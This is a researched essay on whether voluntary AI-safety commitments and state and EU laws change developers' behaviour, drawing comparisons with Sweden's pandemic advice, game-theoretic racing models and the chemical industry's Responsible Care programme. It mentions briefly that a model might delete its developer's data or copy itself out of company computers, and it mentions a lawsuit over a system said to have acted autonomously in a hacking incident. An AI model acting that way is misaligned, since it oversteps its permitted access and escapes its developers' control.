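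Two other critics warned that developers' interests may differ from the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" without knowing that developers' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Sweden's Public Health Agency may have been wrong about the virus, but it largely avoided this conflict because it had no product to launch.

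### Six points of comparison

The table compares the Swedish advice of 2020 with the newest joint commitment and with the frameworks that developers write alone.

| | Swedish advice | White House accord | A developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The Public Health Agency | Mainly Zuckerberg, with help from Nvidia's chief executive and officials | The developer |
| How precise it is | From clear ("stay at home with symptoms") to vague ("non-essential" travel) | Clear about who checks and by when, vague about the controls | Often names capabilities and the safeguards they require |
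| Whom it addresses | Everyone, or a group such as the over-70s | Six companies that chose to sign | The developer itself |
| Who holds the relevant knowledge | The agency, about the virus | Mostly the companies | The developer |
| Who can see compliance | Other people, and researchers with phone records | The company, its board and its auditor | Mainly the developer |
| How one leaves | One ignores it, but the advice still applies | A company stops, with no stated penalty | The developer rewrites it |

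The accord's origins show how far a commitment can be from official advice, even when a president signs it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. A Swedish equivalent would be a large restaurant chain drafting the rules on crowding and inviting its competitors to sign, although officials did help shape the accord's text.

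That isn't necessarily bad, since people who run a business often know which precautions are practical. A more important difference is that a developer learns nothing about its model from its own promise. The Swedish advice to over-70s may have worked partly as a warning, and in Japan information about the epidemic seems to have mattered much more than the government's request. If much of the Swedish response was to information, commitments lack an important part of what made the advice work.

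A commitment may still inform other people. Employees, for example, learn what they can hold managers to, and competitors learn what to expect. A developer can also learn something new from the tests, but only if it would not have run them anyway.

The government has some knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the federal government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts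 the administration’s stance*, 2026).

This request is the closest American counterpart to the Swedish advice, because a public authority with its own expertise is asking someone else to act. But any Swede could read the agency's advice, while the voluntary framework that followed the order in August is not public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a company has complied with it.

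Even when a developer publishes a commitment, outsiders often can't see whether the developer is keeping it. In Stockholm, anyone on a packed train could see that it was packed, and phone records showed how far people travelled on average. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but usually not how long the tests took or what staff thought of the results. Duball describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before a serious hacking incident. Without the emails, few people outside the company could have known. Trump gave reporters a related reason for self-policing, saying that it would be very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

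The external auditors could narrow this gap if they get enough access and can publish what they find. The summaries of the accord mention reports to the board but not to the public.

The effect of partial compliance also depends on how many people or companies are addressed. If a third of Stockholm's commuters ignore the advice, the other two thirds still make the trains emptier and slow the virus. But if one of six signatories releases a dangerous model, it could cause most of the harm the others are trying to prevent, and so could a company that never signed.

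The developers' frameworks differ most from Sweden's advice in that the developers can rewrite them, whereas a Swede who found the advice inconvenient could ignore it but not change it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. A company that revises a promise before acting has not broken it, so it can keep a perfect compliance record while lowering its standards.

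The third premise therefore holds only in a limited sense. AI developers' commitments and Swedish advice both set expectations for conduct without imposing fines, but they differ in almost everything else that might explain why people responded.

### Promises with law behind them

Some commitments no longer depend on goodwill alone. Three laws require large developers to do things that they had earlier only promised.

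| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
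| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is the clearest example of how a statute can make a voluntary text enforceable. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but mostly leaves the content to the developer.

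Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards. The company's own tests show that a new model has this capability, but a competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model before the experts have finished. In 2024, the release would have broken a promise, and critics could have complained. Since January 2026, a California statute has made the company's own rule legally binding, so the release would also break the law, and the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million.

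The developer could have avoided this by changing its framework first. SB 53 allows that, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore still drop a commitment, but it has to do so publicly. The law also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the next framework vague.

SB 53 does not automatically cover a developer's other promises. If Google failed to hire an auditor by 31 December, it would miss a deadline under the White House accord, but it would violate SB 53 only if its own framework contained the same promise. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, which may be why a private lawsuit over the OpenAI hacking incident relies on a Californian computer fraud law instead. According to Duball, the lawsuit cites the AI law only to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself on the grounds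 that the system acted autonomously.

The EU's arrangement is the closest match to Swedish general advice. The AI Act imposes the legal duty, and a separate code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet it. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this another way. Swedish general advice related to the Communicable Diseases Act in roughly the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

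A Swede who ignored the general advice was very unlikely to face legal consequences, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer that neglects the duty underlying the EU code. If developers follow the code, that will therefore be poor evidence that advice works without penalties.

The American state laws could still lose their force. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted it as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), and Duball described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of September. OpenAI has suggested the opposite approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that this would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

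OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a standards body of their own, modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most American brokers must by law belong to that regulator, which can fine or expel them.

### Pressure without a statute

A government can also put pressure on companies without passing a law about their promises. Swedes knew that harsher measures might follow the advice, and American developers have had a more concrete warning. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. After that, developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a review, even if it is formally voluntary.

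The Super Intelligence Force has also used language that would be unusual for advice. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Yet on the day of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for "guardrails". Developers therefore have some reason to fear punishment, but little way of knowing which broken promise would lead to it.

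Legislation is probably becoming more likely. The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law, and LaCasse reports that members of Congress expect new debates on AI safety once Democrats take control in January. The possibility of legislation makes the commitments more like the Swedish advice than their wording suggests. But this doesn't help the argument much, because a company that keeps its promise in order to avoid a stricter law is responding partly to law.

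## Why firms may respond differently from citizens

The argument's fourth premise, that AI developers have the motives that made Swedes respond, is only partly true. Unlike a commuter who stays at home, a developer that delays a release often protects other people more than itself, and it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait. Developers also have some reasons for caution that commuters didn't, such as the risk of being sued, but most of these depend on the law or on outsiders noticing what a developer has done.

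### Who cut back without a shutdown

Bank records from Denmark and Sweden help show who changed their behaviour without a law and who did so mainly because of one. In *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) studied about 760,000 customers of Danske Bank in Denmark and about 100,000 in Sweden. The epidemic took off in both countries in the last week of February and at first grew at a similar pace. Denmark announced a shutdown on 11 March and soon closed shopping malls, cinemas, nightclubs and hairdressers, while most Swedish businesses stayed open. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* describes the Danish approach as "sticks" and the Swedish approach as "sermons".

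Andersen and colleagues added up card payments, cash withdrawals, mobile payments and online invoices, and compared each day of 2020 with the same weekday a year earlier. They then subtracted the gap for January and early February from the gap for 11 March to 5 April. In Sweden, spending went from 1.3 per cent above the previous year's to 23.5 per cent below it, a fall of about 25 per cent. In Denmark it went from 2.9 per cent above to 25.9 per cent below, a fall of about 29 per cent. They attribute the difference of 3.9 percentage points to the Danish restrictions. The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020), which summarises the published version of the study, gives a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 5 points.

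The average difference was small, but the results for the young and the old were opposite. Spending fell about 10 points more in Denmark than in Sweden among people aged 18 to 29, but about 5 points less among people aged 70 and over, even though the Danish shutdown had closed many of the places where they spent money.

Andersen and colleagues attribute this to differences in risk. Young people had little to fear from the virus, so many of them would have kept going out if the bars had stayed open. Closing the bars slowed its spread, which made it safer for older people to go shopping or take a train. Consistent with this, older Danes cut back somewhat more than older Swedes on restaurants and personal care, which the law restricted heavily, but less on ordinary shops and public transport.

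If this is right, the people in most danger went out less even without a law, while those who mainly endangered others changed their behaviour more when a law required it. An AI developer whose model could help a stranger make a weapon seems closer to the second group.

The age pattern has other possible explanations. Older Swedes had received their own recommendation on 16 March, so part of the 5-point gap may be due to that advice rather than to a higher risk of infection. The study also covers less than four weeks after the shutdown, which gave older Danes little time to notice that going out had become safer. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers point out that young people spend a larger share of their money on socialising, so closing bars would reduce their total spending more even if they were as cautious as older people. They also suggest that young people might be "less civic-minded",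 but the bank data can't show this.

Andersen and colleagues also conclude that the virus itself caused most of the fall in both countries. But bank records, like phone records, can't separate the effect of fear from that of official advice.

### When a precaution is worth taking

A simple model helps to explain why the same advice might move one person and not another. Suppose a person or firm takes a precaution if:

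b + n + q ≥ c

Here b is the benefit of the precaution to whoever takes it, such as a lower risk of falling ill, and c is the cost of the precaution. The loss from breaking a norm is n, which includes guilt, other people's disapproval and damage to a reputation. The expected penalty is q, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. External harm, such as infecting others, is not in the formula, so even a large harm affects the decision only if something turns it into one of the other terms.

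Official advice and a developer's own commitment can affect these terms in different ways.

| Term | Official advice | A developer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| b, own benefit | Can raise it, by warning people that they are in danger | Changes little, unless the developer learns something from tests it would not otherwise have run |
| n, cost of breaking a norm | Raises it, by telling everyone what to expect of each other | Raises it, because critics can point to the broken promise |
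| q, expected penalty | No direct effect, though people may expect a law to follow | No direct effect, unless a law makes the promise binding |
| c, cost of the precaution | Can lower it, for example if employers let staff work from home | Can lower it, if competitors make and keep the same promise |

A hypothetical 72-year-old has lunch with friends in a restaurant every Thursday. In illustrative numbers, the lunch is worth 8, avoiding the risk of infection is worth 5, and avoiding the friends' mild disapproval of anyone who takes risks is worth 1. There is no penalty for going, so the reasons to stay at home total 6. This is less than 8, so the 72-year-old goes.

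Then the Public Health Agency advises people over 70 to avoid such contact. The 72-year-old takes the danger a little more seriously, so b rises to 6, and going out now feels irresponsible, so n rises to 3. The total is 9, and the 72-year-old stays at home.

A 25-year-old who values the same lunch at 8 might have a b of only 1. Even if advice to the whole population raises n to 3, the total is 4, less than the 8 the lunch is worth, so the 25-year-old goes. If the 25-year-old has the virus without knowing it, the expected harm to the other guests might be 10, which would make staying at home worthwhile for everyone taken together, but that harm is external and doesn't affect the decision. The Danish Government dealt with this by closing restaurants to seated guests, which removed the choice instead of trying to change b or n.

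In another illustrative example, a developer can release a model today or hold it back for a month of further tests. The tests would remove a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer $500 million and other people $5 billion. Removing that risk is worth 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million, to the developer. Testing would also spare it the $5 million in reputational damage from releasing an undertested model, but the delay would cost it $40 million in lost sales. Since the total benefit of $15 million is much less than $40 million, the developer releases the model today.

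If the developer has publicly promised to run the tests, breaking that promise might raise the reputational cost to $15 million. Skipping the tests would then cost it $25 million in total, which is still less than the $40 million cost of delay, so it releases the model. But the tests would also have spared other people an expected loss of $100 million. Leaving aside what users lose by waiting, the $40 million delay would have prevented $110 million of expected harm.

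The promise is not useless in this example. It would change the decision if the delay cost between $15 million and $25 million, perhaps because no competitor was about to launch. At a lower cost the developer would have run the tests anyway, and at a higher cost it would break the promise. More generally, raising n by some amount Δ has an additional effect only if:

0 < c − (b + n + q) ≤ Δ

with n taken at its value before the rise. In other words, the one who decides must have been leaning against the precaution, but only slightly.

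On any given day, many of Stockholm's two million people will be close to staying at home, so even mild advice changes some decisions. If six AI companies each decide on a few major releases a year, there may be no company close to delaying one. The average effect of a voluntary safety commitment could then be zero for a long time, or a single commitment could delay a very important model.

The size of the penalty also matters. The developer in the example would wait only if it faced an expected penalty of at least $15 million on top of its promise. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. A 5 per cent chance of paying that maximum would add $30 million to q, which is enough to make the developer wait.

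### Concern for other people

A model that assumes people ignore harm to others is too pessimistic. In *Prosociality predicts health behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) tested 967 Swedes in April 2020. Each could earn extra money by making it more likely that a stranger would lose $10. To keep participants from trying to make their answers match, the researchers did not mention the virus in this test and asked about health behaviour in a separate survey at least a week earlier.

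When each extra 20 per cent of risk to the stranger earned the participant only 50 cents, over 70 per cent of participants put the stranger at no risk. When it earned them $10, 34 per cent still refused. People who put strangers at less risk also reported more careful behaviour during the pandemic. The most considerate participants scored 0.4 standard deviations higher than the least considerate on an index of behaviour that mainly protects others, such as isolating with symptoms. The difference was still about 0.3 after the researchers allowed for worries about infection and attitudes to risk.

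These are correlations, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. But some participants had answered a question about giving to good causes in 2018, before the pandemic could influence what they said, and those answers also predicted their behaviour in 2020.

A better formula would therefore include some concern for others:

b + n + q + aE ≥ c

where E is the external harm and a is the weight that the person or firm gives it, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for counting it as fully as harm to oneself. With E at 10 and a at 0.5, the 25-year-old's total rises from 4 to 9, and the lunch is off. The developer's total reaches $40 million with a weight of only 0.15, because the harm to other people is so large.

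Commitments can work even if developers are not unusually altruistic. Many leaders and staff at AI companies may care as much about strangers as the Swedes in the experiment did. However, the share of participants who refused to endanger a stranger fell by half or more as the reward grew, and a major release is worth far more than $10. Company leaders also answer to investors, and may believe that a less careful competitor will cause the harm anyway if they wait.

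Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, built a full economic model of the same problem. In its simplest form, a person's risk of infection at any moment is:

β × own activity × other people's activity × share of people infected

where β represents how easily the virus spreads. Each person chooses how much to go out by weighing the pleasure of it against this risk. When few people are infected, the risk is close to zero and a self-interested person carries on as normal. But early infections multiply, so the best policy in the model reduces activity immediately and keeps it lower for a long time.

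The researchers set the model's values from outside evidence and compared its predictions with American data from March to June 2020. Much of the fall in activity was consistent with self-interest alone. The expected cost of the pandemic was $12,700 per person if people acted on their own, and $8,100 under the best policy. The $4,600 difference is roughly the cost of ignoring harm to others, and most of it comes from deaths that more distancing would have prevented. These results come from a model of the United States, not from measurements in Sweden, but they show how people can change their behaviour a great deal for selfish reasons and still do much less than would be best for everyone.

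### When a rival may release first

An AI developer that keeps a voluntary safety commitment might fall behind a rival that doesn't. Swedes who stayed at home faced no such competition from neighbours who went out. Suppose two firms have each finished a model and must decide whether to delay it for more tests. The numbers are illustrative profits.

| | Firm B delays | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
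| Firm A delays | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Firm A releases | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Each firm earns 10 if both delay and 8 if both release. But if B delays, A can earn 12 by releasing, and if B releases, A earns only 4 by delaying. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release. A promise to delay doesn't change this unless breaking it carries a penalty, even if each firm fully expects the other to keep its word.

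Now suppose that a firm pays a penalty p if it releases early. If its rival delays, the firm earns 12 − p by releasing and 10 by delaying, so delaying is better if p is above 2. Joint delay is then stable, because neither firm gains by releasing alone. If its rival releases, the firm earns 8 − p by releasing and 4 by delaying, so delaying is better only if p is above 4. A penalty above 4 therefore makes delaying the better choice whatever the rival does.

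Between 2 and 4, each firm wants to do what it expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will delay with probability x, it does better by delaying when:

x ≥ (4 − p) / 2

With a penalty of 3, a firm should delay if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to delay too. A recommendation or joint commitment can therefore have a large effect without adding to the penalty. If both firms initially put that likelihood at 40 per cent and a public announcement raises their estimates to 60 per cent, both switch from releasing to delaying. Watanabe and Yabu's suggestion about why Japanese companies sent staff home in April 2020 relies on the same mechanism.

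The penalty in this game can be any loss a firm suffers because it released early, such as a fine or the loss of customers who no longer trust it. But the game assumes that both firms prefer joint delay to joint release. If they earned more when both released early than when both delayed, they would have no shared interest in delaying, and the public would bear the harm.

A shared danger can also take the place of a penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, much as it is with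 a penalty between 2 and 4.

The model shows how profit-seeking firms could restrain themselves without a government, partly because each firm can respond if the other speeds up. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can react. External auditors could help if competitors learned enough from them to be confident that nobody was racing in secret.

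Some public statements by AI leaders are consistent with this kind of game. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Leaders who would prefer a joint delay but fear delaying alone would make such statements, but so might leaders who don't expect to be held to them.

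Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. The model follows three companies from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to making models more capable. The probability of a catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the rule. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions rather than findings, and Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

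In Gan's model, companies race for two reasons. Each bears only part of the danger it adds, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Gan removed these two forces from the model one at a time, in both orders, and averaged the results. Competition for the prize explains 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing if the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if it starts at 25 per cent. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger. These shares depend partly on an assumption about the strength of competition, which Gan set to make the companies race as fast as the scenario required.

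The external harm in this model is only harm to other AI companies, so the common rule maximises the companies' combined gains without counting anyone else's losses. Including the public's losses would strengthen the case for a rule.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord does not slow the race at all, since it sets no limit on speed and was never meant to. Gan acknowledges that its audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. But the model's result is a good reason to doubt that promises about audits will make a developer wait while its competitors move ahead.

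Experiments suggest that people respond to competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier actions. Differences in participants' willingness to take risks could not fully explain the results.

Behaviour in such games depends heavily on the rewards researchers set. In one game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a player whose rival is safe earns 2.4 in a round by being unsafe and 1.0 by being safe. If the rival is unsafe, the figures are 2.0 and 0.6. Unsafe development is also faster, and its only drawback is a growing risk to the player who chooses it. These experiments show how people behave when unsafe development is rewarded this much, but they can't show how much a real AI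 company gains from it.

### Promises backed by sanctions

If competition is the problem, companies might agree in advance to punish any company that breaks a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this idea with a model of two teams racing to develop an AI technology. Taking safety precautions costs money and limits a team to speed 1, while a team that skips them advances at a higher speed, s. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but a team that skipped precautions has a probability r of losing everything in a disaster.

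For a short race, the model gives three ranges of risk:

- If r is below 1 − 1/s, the teams are better off as a group taking risks, and they do.
- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), they are better off being safe, and they are.
- Between these values, they would be better off as a group being safe, but competition leads them to take risks.

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, competition causes the problem when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent.

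Before racing, two teams can agree to act safely. If one then cheats, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that refuses to agree can take risks without punishment. The researchers simulated a population in which teams tend to copy whichever strategies do well. They found that this arrangement reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range, often by more than a system that punished any team that took risks. When r was low, it also left teams free to take risks that were worth taking for the group, which general punishment discouraged.

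In the model, refusing to sign doesn't become the winning strategy because the successful signatories make their caution conditional. They act safely with a partner who has also signed but take risks against one who hasn't, so a team that refuses gains no speed advantage over them. OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards is somewhat similar. The condition protects a careful company from losing the race, but it also means that one company outside the agreement can restart the race for everyone.

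The sanctions also have to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams kept signing agreements and breaking them. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, which would raise n in the precaution model.

The paper studies commitments that are voluntary only in the sense that nobody has to sign. A team that signs and then cheats faces a sanction, whereas the White House accord has no stated penalty, so the paper's title may mislead readers into thinking that it supports commitments like the accord. The model also assumes that cheats get caught, which is far from certain when a developer holds most of the evidence about its own tests.

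A more serious problem is that a disaster in this model hurts only the teams that took the risk, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable for the group as a whole. If the disaster also harmed millions of people outside the race, the range in which taking risks is best would shrink and could disappear. The freedom to refuse the agreement, which the researchers regard as an advantage, would then look much worse.

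### Staff, customers, courts and insurers

In some ways, developers have much more to lose than the 25-year-old at lunch, so the comparison so far is a little unfair to them. A commuter who ignores official advice is hard to notice on a crowded train, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and journalists, researchers and politicians watch each of them closely. If one of them broke a well-known promise, many people would want to know why. The reputational cost, n, could therefore be much higher for such a company than for almost any individual.

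Engineers who joined an AI developer because they believed its promises may object, resign or tell a reporter if managers break them. A hospital or bank that builds its services on a model needs to know that the developer tested it, and can switch to a competitor if it loses confidence. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) considers the threat of boycotts as one reason firms cut pollution further than the law requires. But customers can react only to what they find out, and many would rather have a more capable model than a better-tested one.

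Courts can go further by making companies pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects that victims of an accident would win compensation for a fifth of their losses, which adds $20 million to its expected penalty. The total in favour of waiting is $35 million with liability but no public promise, and $25 million with the promise but no liability. Both totals are below the $40 million cost of delay. With both liability and the promise, the total is $45 million, so the developer waits. A commitment may therefore work best when it adds to legal liability rather than replacing it.

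A broken promise could also increase a developer's liability if a court treated the promise as evidence that the developer knew which precautions were reasonable. An insurer that covers such claims would have reason to ask about testing, and could charge more or refuse cover if the answers were poor. Both effects are weaker for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster harms its victims more without costing the company more.

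*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models of human behaviour, argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall "first and most directly" on developers and their immediate users. It contrasts them with the owners of nuclear weapons, who are less exposed to accidental catastrophes from their own arsenals. If that is right, developers benefit more from their own precautions than most of the examples above suggest, which makes them more like the 72-year-old than the 25-year-old.

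Developers may keep their safety promises much more reliably when the danger is to themselves than when it is mainly to other people. For example, a model that deletes its developer's data or copies itself out of the company's computers harms the developer from the start, while a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon mainly harms people who never used it.

### The threat of regulation

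Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, reason that campaigning for a new law takes consumers time and money, so they won't campaign if firms improve their conduct enough. They tested this with data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Where membership rose, firms released less.

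This is evidence that companies respond to something other than a fine they already face, but the measure is indirect. A place with more conservationists probably also has more employees, customers and neighbours who dislike pollution. Firms may have been responding to them rather than to the prospect of a law.

The threat of regulation can also lead companies to do only enough to remove that threat. In the model of company reporting in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019), firms reveal more when stricter rules are likely, but mostly just enough to deter them. Firms can also free-ride, because every firm benefits if the industry avoids a law, including any that did nothing to help. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that modest rules firms set for themselves can pre-empt much stronger public ones.

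Swedes also knew in 2020 that harsher measures might follow if they ignored the advice, so citizens and AI developers may share the motive of avoiding stricter rules. But the Swedish authorities could judge from infections and hospital admissions whether people were doing enough. Legislators have no comparable figures for the safety of a model before its release. A developer that mainly wants to avoid a law might therefore publish a detailed safety framework and appoint a respected auditor, yet skip an expensive test that nobody outside the company knows about.

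## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and researchers have compared those that made them with those that didn't. The better studies mostly find that the promises had little or no effect. In the American chemical industry, members of the best-known programme seem to have polluted at least as much as they would have if they hadn't joined, though they may have had fewer accidents.

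### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

EPOnline's *Study* (2008) describes research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides on more than 30,000 firms. Those that stayed out of voluntary environmental programmes did 7.7 per cent better than those that took part. It would be easy to conclude that the programmes made firms worse, but firms choose whether to join, and the choice may depend on how clean they already are. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

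Gap = (members' results − members' results had they not joined) + (members' results had they not joined − non-members' results)

The part that compares members with themselves is the additional effect. The rest is *selection*, the difference that would have existed without any programme.

Suppose members cut their pollution by 10 per cent and non-members by 6 per cent. If the members had already planned to cut 9 per cent, the programme added only 1 percentage point. Now suppose members cut only 4 per cent, but would have cut 1 per cent without the programme because they run old plants. The programme then added 3 percentage points, even though its members cut less than non-members.

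Clean firms may join to advertise what they already do. Dirty firms may join to hide among them, which economists call *adverse selection*. Membership can also work like insurance, because after an accident a firm can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. If a firm then makes less effort because it feels protected, the programme has done harm through *moral hazard*, which, unlike selection, is a real effect of the programme.

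### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

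The six codes of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary programme, contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The code on pollution asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle achieve by using less office paper. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled none of them for falling short.

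In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with what its size and branch of the industry would predict.

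Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, a period in which membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

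The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a fall in members' releases would not by itself show that the programme worked. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme helped push non-members to improve, and comparing them with members would understate its effect.

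Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to deal with selection, as Garz and Zhuang did with Swedish newspapers. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One set of instruments came from each firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would then also cover its Louisiana plant. If the New Jersey pressure has no other effect in Louisiana, it can help isolate the effect of membership there.

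Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

This estimate is biased if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana by another route. Responsible Care would look better than it was if Dow copied cleaner techniques from one plant to the other, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The size of the effect is also unstable. A working-paper version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reports no average reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the model. None of these estimates shows that the programme led members to cut pollution.

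The same economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. The estimate was only 0.66 when they matched members with similar-looking non-members, but even that reduction would save about $180 million a year.

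The results for pollution and accidents are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A programme that spreads good practice may help firms do what is already in their interest without making them do much for anyone else. That would also fit the older Swedes and Danes who cut back mainly when they were in danger themselves, but these studies can't confirm this explanation.

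### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that every member would need certification from an independent auditor. The system started in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

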